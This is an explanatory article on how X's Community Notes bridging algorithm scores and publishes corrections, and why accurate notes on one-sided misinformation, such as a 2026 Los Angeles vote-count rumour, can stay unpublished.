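# How bridging algorithms could be changed to keep accurate corrections when misinformation is one-sided

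## How a bridging algorithm decides which corrections appear

A bridging algorithm selects items approved by people who usually disagree, which are often not the items with the most approval. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach short corrections to misleading posts. X tells its users that a note appears publicly if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

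The rule makes it hard for one political camp to use corrections to attack the other, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto over them. When one side shares more false claims than the other, most corrections concern that side's posts and still need approval from that side's raters. Researchers and platforms have proposed remedies ranging from new ways of weighting raters to notes written by experts, and nearly all change some part of the scoring described below.

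### From proposal to publication

Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors must have been active on the platform for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a note. Other contributors, the raters, mark the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick reasons such as a missing source or biased language. Since July 2025 X has also let outside developers submit notes written by AI systems, though the ratings still come from people. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

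Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings. As ratings arrive, the algorithm may change the status to Helpful (in full, "Currently Rated Helpful"), which makes the note visible to everyone under the post, or to Not Helpful, which can count against the note's author and the raters who liked it. All other notes keep their starting status. The name Needs More Ratings is a little misleading, since a note with hundreds of sharply divided ratings has the same status as one that hardly anyone has seen.

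Under rules from March 2025, X waits at least 30 minutes to publish a note after it qualifies as Helpful, and shows contributors a preview in the meantime to gather more ratings. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status. A note's status can keep changing until X locks it two weeks after the note was created. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of notes, and that a published note appears an average of 26 hours after the post.

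Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), it built the first version on X's open-source algorithm and now combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into one score. Meta's *Community Notes* page, last updated in September 2026, says that people who have disagreed in their past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. A contributor's ratings count only after the first ten, and a published note's status locks after two weeks. Meta has fully launched the feature only in the United States and is testing it in 16 Latin American countries. YouTube and TikTok have piloted comparable features. Independent research concentrates on X because X publishes its scoring code and releases the notes and ratings daily, while Meta's algorithm is closed.

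### The core model

The algorithm works on a very large, mostly empty table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Laprevotte gives its current size as about 3 million notes by 1.5 million raters. A Helpful rating enters the table as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The model then tries to reproduce each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = global mean + rater generosity + note intercept + (rater viewpoint factor × note viewpoint factor)

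Twitter's researchers introduced this formula for Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains its parts. The global mean measures how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful. Rater generosity is how much more lenient or severe a particular rater is than this average.

Each rater and each note has a viewpoint factor, a positive or negative number that gives its position on a line. The model multiplies the two factors, so it predicts a higher rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and a lower one when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these positions from the ratings alone, placing people who rate the same notes similarly close together. In practice the line is largely political. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) cite a comparison with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries that found the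 line matched a left–right axis, though they argue that one line is too few.

A note's score is its note intercept, the part of its ratings that neither generous raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain. It can be read as how far above their usual level a rater exactly in the middle of the line would rate the note.

The algorithm estimates all these quantities together by choosing the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the global mean and of every intercept, including rater generosity, but 0.03 times the square of every viewpoint factor. The penalty on an intercept is therefore five times the penalty on a factor of the same size.

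A note rated by only one camp shows why the imbalance arises. Suppose these raters all have a viewpoint factor of 1 and would normally give an average of 0.5, but all mark the note Helpful. The model has to account for an extra 0.5, which could mean that the note is good or that it is partisan in a way that suits this camp. Ratings from one side are not enough to distinguish these explanations. With many ratings, the split that minimises X's penalties puts about 0.08 into the note intercept and 0.42 into the note's viewpoint factor. In effect, the model attributes most of the extra support to partisanship unless raters on the other side also find the note helpful. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered publishing a bad note more harmful to the programme than leaving a good one unpublished. The same penalty also lowers the score of any note with few ratings, so such a note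 needs more ratings to score well.

In X's core model, a note becomes Helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 (the publication threshold) and its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. Laprevotte lists further conditions, including a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings. According to the dataset paper *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), only notes that describe a post as potentially misleading appear in public. Wojcik and colleagues set the intercept cut-off for Not Helpful at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives it as −0.05.

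The algorithm leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then fits the model once, gives every note a provisional status, and checks how often each rater's early ratings matched those statuses. The 2022 version dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time, along with note writers whose notes had done badly, and fitted the model again on the rest. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings.

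Andreou and Sirivianos checked how much the note intercept matters by refitting the model on X's public data. Their estimated intercepts separated notes X had published from notes it had marked Not Helpful almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The viewpoint factor alone did no better than chance. The two thresholds still don't fully explain which notes X publishes, since only 59.2% of those published between November 2025 and August 2026 cleared both in Laprevotte's refit. Part of the gap arises because the refit reproduces X's core model only moderately well, and part because X now runs other scoring models alongside the core model.

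### An example with two camps

A small calculation shows how each side must rate a note for it to reach the threshold. It assumes that there are two camps of equal size, with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, and that every rater would give an average note 0.5. It leaves out the penalties.

Everyone in the first camp marks a certain note Helpful, so that camp's average is 1. In the second camp, 30% mark it Helpful and 70% mark it Not Helpful, so the average is 0.30. The mean across both camps is 0.65, which is 0.15 above the baseline, so the note intercept is 0.15. The note's viewpoint factor is 0.35 because the two camps' averages lie 0.35 on either side of the mean. The note stays unpublished because its intercept is well below the required 0.40.

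Reaching 0.40 would require a mean rating of 0.90. The first camp's mean rating is already at the maximum, so the second camp's would have to rise to 0.80.

| Second camp's ratings that are Helpful | Mean rating | Note intercept | Note viewpoint factor | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
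| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |

Somewhat Helpful ratings count half as much as Helpful ratings, so the second camp could also reach 0.80 with 60% Helpful and 40% Somewhat Helpful. Either way, a bare majority in that camp is not enough, even when the other camp is unanimous.

When the camps are the same size, the intercept is the average rating minus the baseline, and the viewpoint factors seem to have no effect. They start to matter when one camp submits more ratings than the other. Suppose 90 raters from the first camp and 10 from the second rate the same note, and each camp's opinion of it is unchanged. Now 93 of the 100 ratings are Helpful, which would look like overwhelming support in a simple count. The model still estimates an average of 1 for the first camp and 0.30 for the second, so the intercept stays at 0.15.

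The 80% figure depends on these simplifying assumptions and should not be taken as a fact about X. Real raters are spread along the line, not clustered at two points, and their usual level of approval varies. The result is sensitive to that baseline. If it were 0.55, the second camp would need to reach 90%. The penalties raise the requirement further for notes with few ratings, and a note must also pass the other filters.

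### Why X dropped majority rule

At first, a Birdwatch note needed 84% of its ratings to be Helpful, and outside researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit this rule. The programme's designers recall in an interview that publishing its code and data made the problem worse (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*). They tried several kinds of algorithm that are harder to manipulate, including variants of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, and found that the bridging model did best.

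Wojcik and colleagues tested the candidate algorithms by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. They showed some respondents only a misleading post and others the post with a note, then asked whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree, while notes chosen by the bridging model made them 41% less likely. Respondents also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. The researchers had used the December survey to pick the winning algorithm, which tends to inflate the winner's result. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

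According to the same paper, the algorithm needs at least a few people on each side who can agree. The researchers acknowledged that it might fail to bring up good notes on contentious political topics, though they said they had not seen this in practice. In the interview, Baxter accepts that if raters who have disagreed before cannot agree on a note, "then no note shows". Coleman defends this by asking whether there is any point in showing a correct note that will not inform people, and adds that a note that looks biased could reduce trust in all the others. The December survey is some evidence against Coleman's first point, because notes picked by the 84% rule, which does not test for agreement across camps, still changed what people believed. However, the bridging algorithm probably chose some of the same notes.

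X made the switch on 28 February 2022 and told contributors about it in a banner above the rating form. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked whether the new rule changed how contributors behave. They fitted the bridging model to the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it, then compared the two periods. After filtering, the data covered 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

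Before the switch, contributors' viewpoint factors formed two distinct peaks. Afterwards, the peaks became less pronounced month by month for both contributors and notes, but the contributors' factors still had two peaks when the data ended. Average rater generosity and average note intercepts did not change significantly.

Bertani and colleagues also mapped who approved of whose notes and used this network to calculate alignment, which measures how neatly contributors divide into two opposing blocs, and antagonism, the share of links that are negative. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while antagonism rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors were rejecting each other's notes more often, but the rejections followed the divide between blocs less closely. One explanation they offer is that newcomers must build up "rating impact" before they can write notes. They do this by rating in line with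 the eventual consensus, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less effort than checking that its sources support it.

The number of raters in the raw data doubled over the period, so newcomers might account for these shifts. But the pattern held in a second analysis limited to contributors who were present both before and after, with alignment dropping to 0.620 and antagonism rising to 0.446. This makes a change in behaviour more plausible, though the study has no control group, so other causes remain possible.

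It provides less evidence about whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators judged each of 160 notes, 80 from before the switch and 80 from after it, on a scale from −100 (all found it unhelpful) to +100 (all found it helpful). The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.155). The notes were a random sample, whatever their status, so the comparison is of the notes people wrote rather than those each algorithm published. Accuracy was only one of several reasons evaluators could give for their verdict.

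### Scorers and filters added since

X now runs several versions of the model and reconciles their results. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), an edit to its public ranking guide, describes three of them. The Core model covers notes whose ratings come mostly from countries where the programme is well established, and the Expansion model serves places where the programme launched recently. Topic models repeat the calculation using only notes on one subject. Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of raters. In November 2025 X added the Gaussian scorer, a second kind of learned model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the Core model has initially evaluated them.

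Other steps can block or reject a note. If a surprising number of raters who would not be expected to call a note "Incorrect" do so, the note must meet a higher threshold or cannot be published. A separate calculation identifies notes that raters tag as harassment or abuse. Another refits the model with invented extra ratings to test how far a note's score could move. Since February 2025, X has also marked a note Not Helpful when both sides dislike it. This requires each side to have at least three raters and an average rating of 0.4 or less, and the average across the two sides to be 0.3 or less.

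Most ratings come from people who saw the post in their own feed, and Wojcik and colleagues observed that followers of a post's author were much more likely than others to rate notes on it. These raters probably already had a view of the subject. To reduce this self-selection, X sometimes asks contributors at random to rate notes, and it labels these population-sampled ratings in its public data. Researchers use them to evaluate proposed changes. In Laprevotte's data, 90.8% of the population-sampled votes on notes that X had published were Helpful, excluding Somewhat Helpful votes. However, a randomly chosen contributor can still reject an accurate note because it corrects their own side.

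## Why accurate corrections go missing when misinformation is one-sided

Misinformation is asymmetric when one political side shares more false or misleading claims than the other. Most research on the United States finds that Republicans share more than Democrats. For example, *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examined the websites that politicians linked to. By one of its two measures, the share of Republicans' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. Sceptics reasonably reply that fact-checkers, journalists and academics usually decide what counts as untrustworthy, and that if they lean left, their judgements could explain the gap.

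In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tried to avoid this objection by using Community Notes, where the bridging rule prevents left-leaning raters from making a note Helpful on their own. They took English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading, then inferred the party of each post's author. Two of their methods used the accounts the author followed. If those two disagreed or one gave no result, they had a language model infer the party from the author's 500 most recent posts. They kept authors only if at least two of the three methods agreed, which left 218,382 notes on posts by 39,140 people.

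| Author of the post | Share of proposed notes | Proposed notes that became Helpful | Number of Helpful notes | Share of Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 60.05% | 10.41% | 13,658 | 69.79% |
| Democrat | 39.95% | 6.78% | 5,911 | 30.21% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many Helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio falls to 1.7 with one of the follower-based methods alone and to 2.1 with the other. Among posts with Helpful notes, Republicans wrote 81.9% of those on health, 73.3% of those on politics and 63.7% of those on the economy. A note on a Republican's post had 63% higher odds of becoming Helpful, after adjusting for the topic and for the poster's followers, verification and volume of posts.

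Republicans don't seem to have received more notes because they posted more. Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", dating from 2014 to November 2024. Republicans' share of posts grew considerably after Elon Musk bought the platform, but Democrats still posted more. The imbalance also doesn't seem to come from Democrats outnumbering Republicans among contributors and writing more notes about their opponents. If it did, the bridging rule should make the imbalance smaller among published notes than among proposed ones, but Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of Helpful ones.

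### From one-sided falsehoods to missing corrections

The worry about bridging starts from this gap and runs as follows:

1. One side shares more false claims than the other.
2. Raters on that side resist notes that correct those claims.
3. The model attributes their resistance to viewpoint, because it follows the same divide as their other ratings.
4. The note intercept stays below the publication threshold.
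5. X withholds an accurate correction, and this happens most often to corrections of the side with more false claims.

Even if the algorithm favours neither party and both sides resist corrections equally, more corrections can go missing from the side that makes more false claims, because there are more of them to begin with.

There is good evidence that Republicans share more false claims, but the size of the gap is uncertain, partly because of deleted posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) raise this problem in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, which covers all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. Among American posts still online with at least one proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors had a Helpful note, against 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors. But people often delete a post after a note appears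 on it. A third of posts with Helpful notes were gone by the time the researchers collected the data, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes had not become Helpful. If left-leaning authors delete corrected posts more readily, the surviving posts exaggerate the difference.

Raters' resistance to corrections of their own side is clear in the viewpoint factors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a viewpoint factor on one side of zero, while 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had one on the other side. A note's factor takes the sign of the raters who favour it, so notes on Republicans' posts nearly always appealed to one camp and notes on Democrats' posts to the other. Some of the resistance is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*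 describes accounts that asked their followers to rate the notes under their posts as unhelpful.

However, partisans do accept some corrections of their own side. An experiment in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared explanatory notes with simple flags from experts. Trump supporters who saw a note rated misleading posts that suited their side 4.5 percentage points more misleading than those who saw a flag. For Biden supporters, the difference was 2.4 points. The participants were judging posts as readers, though, and a contributor who accepts that a claim is false may still not want a note to appear under it.

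The way the model works implies that it attributes this resistance to viewpoint, and the data support this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed X users on their country's main political divide based on which members of parliament they followed. An author's position on that divide predicted the sign of the viewpoint factor of notes on the author's posts, with an average score of 0.81 across 13 countries (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In some countries the line also partly reflected attitudes to elites, and Andreou and Sirivianos treat distrust of institutions as a separate, second line of disagreement. The model has no access to raters' motives, so it cannot distinguish a rater who sincerely finds a note unfair from one who is protecting an ally.

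The arithmetic then gives the note a low intercept, as the earlier two-camp example showed. More support from the side that already likes the note may not help, and Laprevotte points out that it can even lower the intercept. This happens if the part of the new rating not explained by the global mean, rater generosity and shared viewpoint is smaller than the note's current intercept. The model already expects approval from a rater who shares the note's viewpoint, so the unexplained part of another Helpful rating from that side may be that small.

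### The case that bridging works

The main objection also comes from Renault and colleagues' figures. The bridging rule published 13,658 notes on Republicans' posts, so right-leaning raters did not block every correction of their own side. It also published a larger share of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts than of those proposed on Democrats' posts. Anyone reading the published notes would see the asymmetry between the parties.

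Many notes may also be rightly withheld. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts during the study period, and only 13 reached Helpful status. Renault and colleagues cite this as an example of why a proposed note is poor evidence that a post is misleading, since polarised discussions attract notes regardless of accuracy. A rule that published every note popular with one camp would publish many of these.

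This is a strong objection to the idea that bridging hides which side shares more falsehoods, but a weaker one to the idea that accurate corrections go missing. Suppose that 700 false posts from one side and 300 from the other each attract an accurate note, and that X publishes one in five from each side. The published notes, 140 and 60, are in the same ratio as the false posts, but 560 corrections are missing on one side and 240 on the other. If the side with more false posts also resists correction more strongly, the published notes will understate the gap. Renault and colleagues did not grade the accuracy of the withheld notes, so their data don't show how many were accurate.

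### Three causes of non-publication

A note can stay unpublished because too few people rated it, because the two sides disagree about it, or because it is bad. Each cause leaves a different pattern in the ratings.

| Cause | How the two sides rate the note | What more ratings of the same kind would do |
|---|---|---|
| Volume shortage | Both rate it well, but there are few ratings | Lift it over the threshold |
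| Deadlock | One side rates it well and the other badly | Leave it below the threshold |
| Weak note | Neither side rates it well | Leave it unpublished or mark it Not Helpful |

Laprevotte's analysis of X's data measures the volume shortage. The penalties in the core model act as if every note began with about nine ratings that add nothing to its score. For a note with *k* ratings, this gives:

note intercept = average surplus × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

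A note's average surplus is how far its ratings exceed, on average, what the global mean, rater generosity and shared viewpoint would predict. To score 0.40, a note needs an average surplus of 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.41 with 500.

Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that failed only the intercept test in a refit of the core model. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had an average surplus of at least 0.40, so they would have qualified if they had received enough further ratings that were as good. But among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from established contributors after their first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

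The remaining two-thirds include mediocre notes as well as divisive ones, so they cannot all be counted as deadlocks. The sample also leaves out the most partisan notes, because notes with a viewpoint factor beyond 0.5 in either direction had already failed another test. The figure does show that many notes need more raters and would gain little from changing how the algorithm handles disagreement.

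Weak notes are harder to count, because a note can score low without being wrong. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* offers a partial guide. It reports that 68.5% of human-written notes that received a verdict became Helpful, while raters rejected the rest, nearly a third. But notes with a verdict are not a random sample, and they exclude deadlocked notes by definition.

A deadlock also doesn't show who is right. An accurate correction and a partisan attack can both appeal to one camp and repel the other, and the algorithm would treat them alike. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ratings.

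### Election notes

If partisan resistance keeps notes from appearing, notes should be published less often on subjects that divide the parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in four elections by comparing election notes with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
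| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The difference was largest in the United States. For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which no political party defends, the figure was 39%. Posts by prominent partisans on both sides rarely received a visible note. Among posts with at least one proposed note, about 3% of Musk's had a note rated Helpful, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account.

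Across all subjects, 85.22% of notes that called a post misleading had neither a Helpful nor a Not Helpful verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared outcomes without judging whether each note was accurate, so part of the election gap could come from worse notes or fewer ratings per note. Mahadevan (2024), writing for the journalism institute Poynter, reported a similarly low rate in the three days before the US election, when fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes became Helpful. Only about 13% of those notes concerned the election.

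*Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), did check whether notes were accurate. CCDH, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, searched notes from 1 January to 25 August 2024 for words about voting. It kept posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total, and of these, only English posts that made factual claims about US elections or candidates. Independent fact-checks contradicted 283 of the posts. CCDH counted a note as accurate if it explained why the post was misleading, cited a reputable source and agreed with a fact-check.

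On 209 of the 283 posts (74%), contributors had proposed an accurate note but X was not showing one. It showed notes on only 20 posts. The 209 posts together had 2.2 billion views. Their most common claims were that the 2020 election was stolen (79 posts) and that Democrats were importing illegal voters (73). Some of the other claims were hostile to Trump, including one that he was no longer eligible to run.

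Each post had at least 150 ratings, so a shortage of ratings probably doesn't explain most of these cases, although a post with many competing notes might have few ratings on each. Of the 209 accurate notes CCDH selected, only one had the status Not Helpful, and the rest still had Needs More Ratings. The 74% figure applies to heavily rated election posts and can't be generalized to Community Notes as a whole. It also relies on fact-checkers' verdicts, a kind of evidence that sceptics distrust, though that objection is weaker when the disputed claim is about an official vote count.

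### The Los Angeles vote count

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. The following night, the Associated Press's automated results feed added a new batch of votes in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included incumbent Karen Bass and Nithya Raman. Sixty seconds later it added votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, the main conservative challenger. In the full batch, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

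Someone took a screenshot during the minute in between. Posts then spread on X saying that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes, which many users took as proof of fraud. One post got 4.6 million views. Musk boosted accounts making the claim, and the rumour reached the President, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026).

The claim was easy to check against the county's published results. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles under the Trump administration, reviewed the county's records and said the claim was false and that every candidate had received votes in every update. McCullough (2026), in *Spencer Pratt didn’t receive zero votes in LA ballot drop*, reached the same conclusion for the fact-checking site PolitiFact on 8 June.

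Contributors quickly wrote many notes in response. In data downloaded on 10 June, the Los Angeles analysis found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes refuted the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status.

The accurate notes had plenty of ratings. The analysis used NoteTracker, a dashboard that tracks both visible and unpublished notes and is described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. NoteTracker separates notes with too few ratings from notes on which raters disagree, and it put nearly all the notes about Pratt in the second category, "No Consensus".

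A few notes were weak. Some only reported that Grok, X's AI assistant, had said the post was correct. X's own tool for drafting notes with AI checked whether the screenshot was real but not whether the count was accurate. Its note on the original viral post said that results showed a batch in which Pratt had received no additional votes. The tool later corrected the text, and the faulty version never appeared in public.

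This case is good evidence of a deadlock because it rules out most other explanations. The official record was clear, a prosecutor from the Trump administration had confirmed it, many notes reported it accurately, and raters had seen them. But the analysis doesn't break down ratings by camp, so we can only infer that conservative raters blocked the notes, though this is likely. Some notes could also have changed status between 10 June and the two-week lock, though the rumour had already spread widely by then. And a single case that drew attention because it failed cannot show how often such failures happen.

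This case is a demanding test for any change to the algorithm. The changed algorithm would have to publish at least one of the 51 accurate notes, preferably while the rumour was still spreading, and keep the eight false ones hidden.

### Meta's first midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with Community Notes. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected the 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A language model classified 1,669 of them (about a quarter) as being about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those.

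Some of the notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had previously barred its fact-checkers from checking. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks. Meta put the programme's average output at 240 notes a day on all subjects, which is small for three platforms of this size.

These figures cannot show how many accurate corrections Meta withheld, because it releases no data on notes that fail to qualify. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, has warned that publication delays and the small number of published notes may limit the programme's effect on misinformation. Outsiders can't yet tell whether so few notes are published because of a shortage of ratings, partisan deadlock or weak notes.

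### Measuring lost notes in a simulation

X's open data don't show which notes deserved to appear, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated notes and raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and every rater a true generosity and viewpoint. They then generated ratings from these values with random noise, ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings, and compared its decisions with those it would have made if it had been given the true values.

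Two error rates matter most here. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful. A platform can usually lower one by accepting more of the other, since a stricter threshold hides more helpful notes along with the unhelpful ones.

In the first test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and neither group was polarised. The algorithm did very well, with a suppression rate of 1.3% and a pollution rate of 7%.

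Real raters see only a small fraction of notes. The main simulations therefore used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, fewer than 1% of those possible, distributed as unevenly as on X. Everyone was still honest, but the suppression rate now exceeded 40% in almost every condition, and 80% when raters differed widely in generosity. The pollution rate came close to 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarised. Both rates rose when raters mostly rated notes that shared their viewpoint, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

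Truong and colleagues estimated both rates at 30–40% in the mildest of these conditions, still far worse than when everyone rated every note. Missing ratings probably explain much of the difference, though the notes in the larger simulations also varied more in helpfulness.

In the simulation, a note is "truly helpful" if its true values would pass X's own tests, including the limit on viewpoint. An accurate note that one camp would always reject may fail those tests. The suppression rate therefore counts good notes that the algorithm misjudges but can miss accurate notes that the algorithm correctly identifies as divisive, so it needs care when applied to one-sided misinformation. CCDH's count is closer to the measure needed for the Los Angeles case. If the 20 displayed notes were accurate, 209 of the 229 posts with an accurate note (91%) were not showing one.

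In another simulation, closer to organised resistance, some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint line and rated everything else honestly. Once these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes on the other side were unaffected. A minority could therefore block accurate corrections of its own side.

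### Silence and false balance

False balance usually means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. A withheld correction can have a similar effect. In the Los Angeles case, official records had refuted the claim, but people who read it on X saw no note and might have assumed the claim was still in dispute.

Viewers can learn very little from the absence of a note. Meta says that a note does not appear if raters disagree about it or agree that it is unhelpful. A post also looks the same if nobody has written a note or if the post is accurate. X never displays notes that confirm a post, so viewers cannot distinguish a claim that was checked and found accurate from one whose correction has not been shown.

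The uncertainty affects many posts that people want checked. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 29,294 posts that X users asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Many did not need correcting, since Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. But contributors had written notes on 4,565 posts (15.6% of the total), and viewers could see a note on only 968 (3.3% of the total).

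Viewers may also take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If the same happens with Community Notes, publishing more notes on scams and fake images could make an uncorrected election rumour look more credible. But the experiment tested warning labels on headlines, so the size of any such effect on X is unknown.

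Telling viewers that raters could not agree would make the absence of a correction less ambiguous, but it carries a similar risk. Viewers could easily take "no consensus" to mean that the evidence about Pratt's votes was mixed, when it was the raters who disagreed.

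## Weighting raters by their record inside the system

If partisan raters block accurate corrections, a platform could give those raters less influence. A platform that doesn't want to decide what is true can identify them only from the ratings. X rewards raters for agreeing with a note's final status. Researchers have instead proposed rewarding them for being consistent or for responding to a note's quality.

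### Agreement with the final status

X compares contributors' ratings with final statuses for two purposes: to decide who may write notes, and to decide whose ratings count.

Rating Impact determines whether a contributor can write notes, but those with low scores can still rate them. When Twitter introduced the score in September 2022, new contributors began at zero and could write notes once they reached five. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note that has no status yet and the note later receives the matching status. It falls when the note receives the opposite status.

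The rater filter, which removes raters with a poor record before the core model's second run, controls whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the programme's documentation, gives this formula:

rater helpfulness = (matches − 10 × abusive notes endorsed) / valid ratings

A match is a valid rating that agrees with the note's final status. A rater has endorsed an abusive note if they marked it Helpful but other raters overwhelmingly tagged it as harassment or abuse. The 66% cut-off applies to this score. A rating is valid only if it comes within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first receives a status other than Needs More Ratings. This prevents raters from improving a poor record by going back to agree with settled notes.

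A rating is also valid only if the note ends up as Helpful or Not Helpful, so ratings on deadlocked notes never count. Suppose a contributor makes 50 valid ratings on scams, fake images and sport, and 42 of them match the note's final status, for a score of 0.84. If the same contributor then marks 200 accurate election notes Not Helpful, and all 200 stay at Needs More Ratings, the score doesn't change. Someone from the same political side who marked all 200 Helpful would gain nothing. Raters who try to block an accurate correction lose points only if X publishes the note anyway.

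The filter is therefore poorly suited to partisan deadlock. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, it also failed to stop a fairly small minority of hostile raters.

### What followed Rating Impact

Rewarding agreement might also change how people rate. *Auditing the Auditors* looks for such a change in X's public data from June 2022 to May 2023. The researchers refitted the core model every week and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. They call the side of the viewpoint line with more raters the majority and the other side the minority, so the labels don't refer to political parties.

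After October, minority raters moved towards the majority. Their share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their average distance from the middle of the line fell from 0.522 to 0.413. New raters could produce the same pattern, so the researchers compared people who were rating before October with people who joined between October and January. The established raters moved towards the majority by 0.049 on average, while the newcomers barely moved.

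They also followed 1,202 people who were active in both periods. Before October, the match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint correlated strongly with the rating (0.79). Afterwards the correlation was 0.53, so these people were following their own side less closely.

The minority share among established raters fell by 6.6 percentage points between the autumn and the new year when the researchers used the 2022 version of X's code, and by 3.0 points when they used the 2025 version.

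The researchers then looked at which notes succeeded. They sorted topics by hand into controversial ones, such as US politics, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Covid-19, and uncontroversial ones, such as films, basketball and scams. Some choices are debatable, such as classing climate as uncontroversial and the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial.

| Topic | Posts whose first note became Helpful, before | After | Change |
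|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 6.1% | 12.6% | +6.5 points |
| Uncontroversial | 6.2% | 19.9% | +13.7 points |

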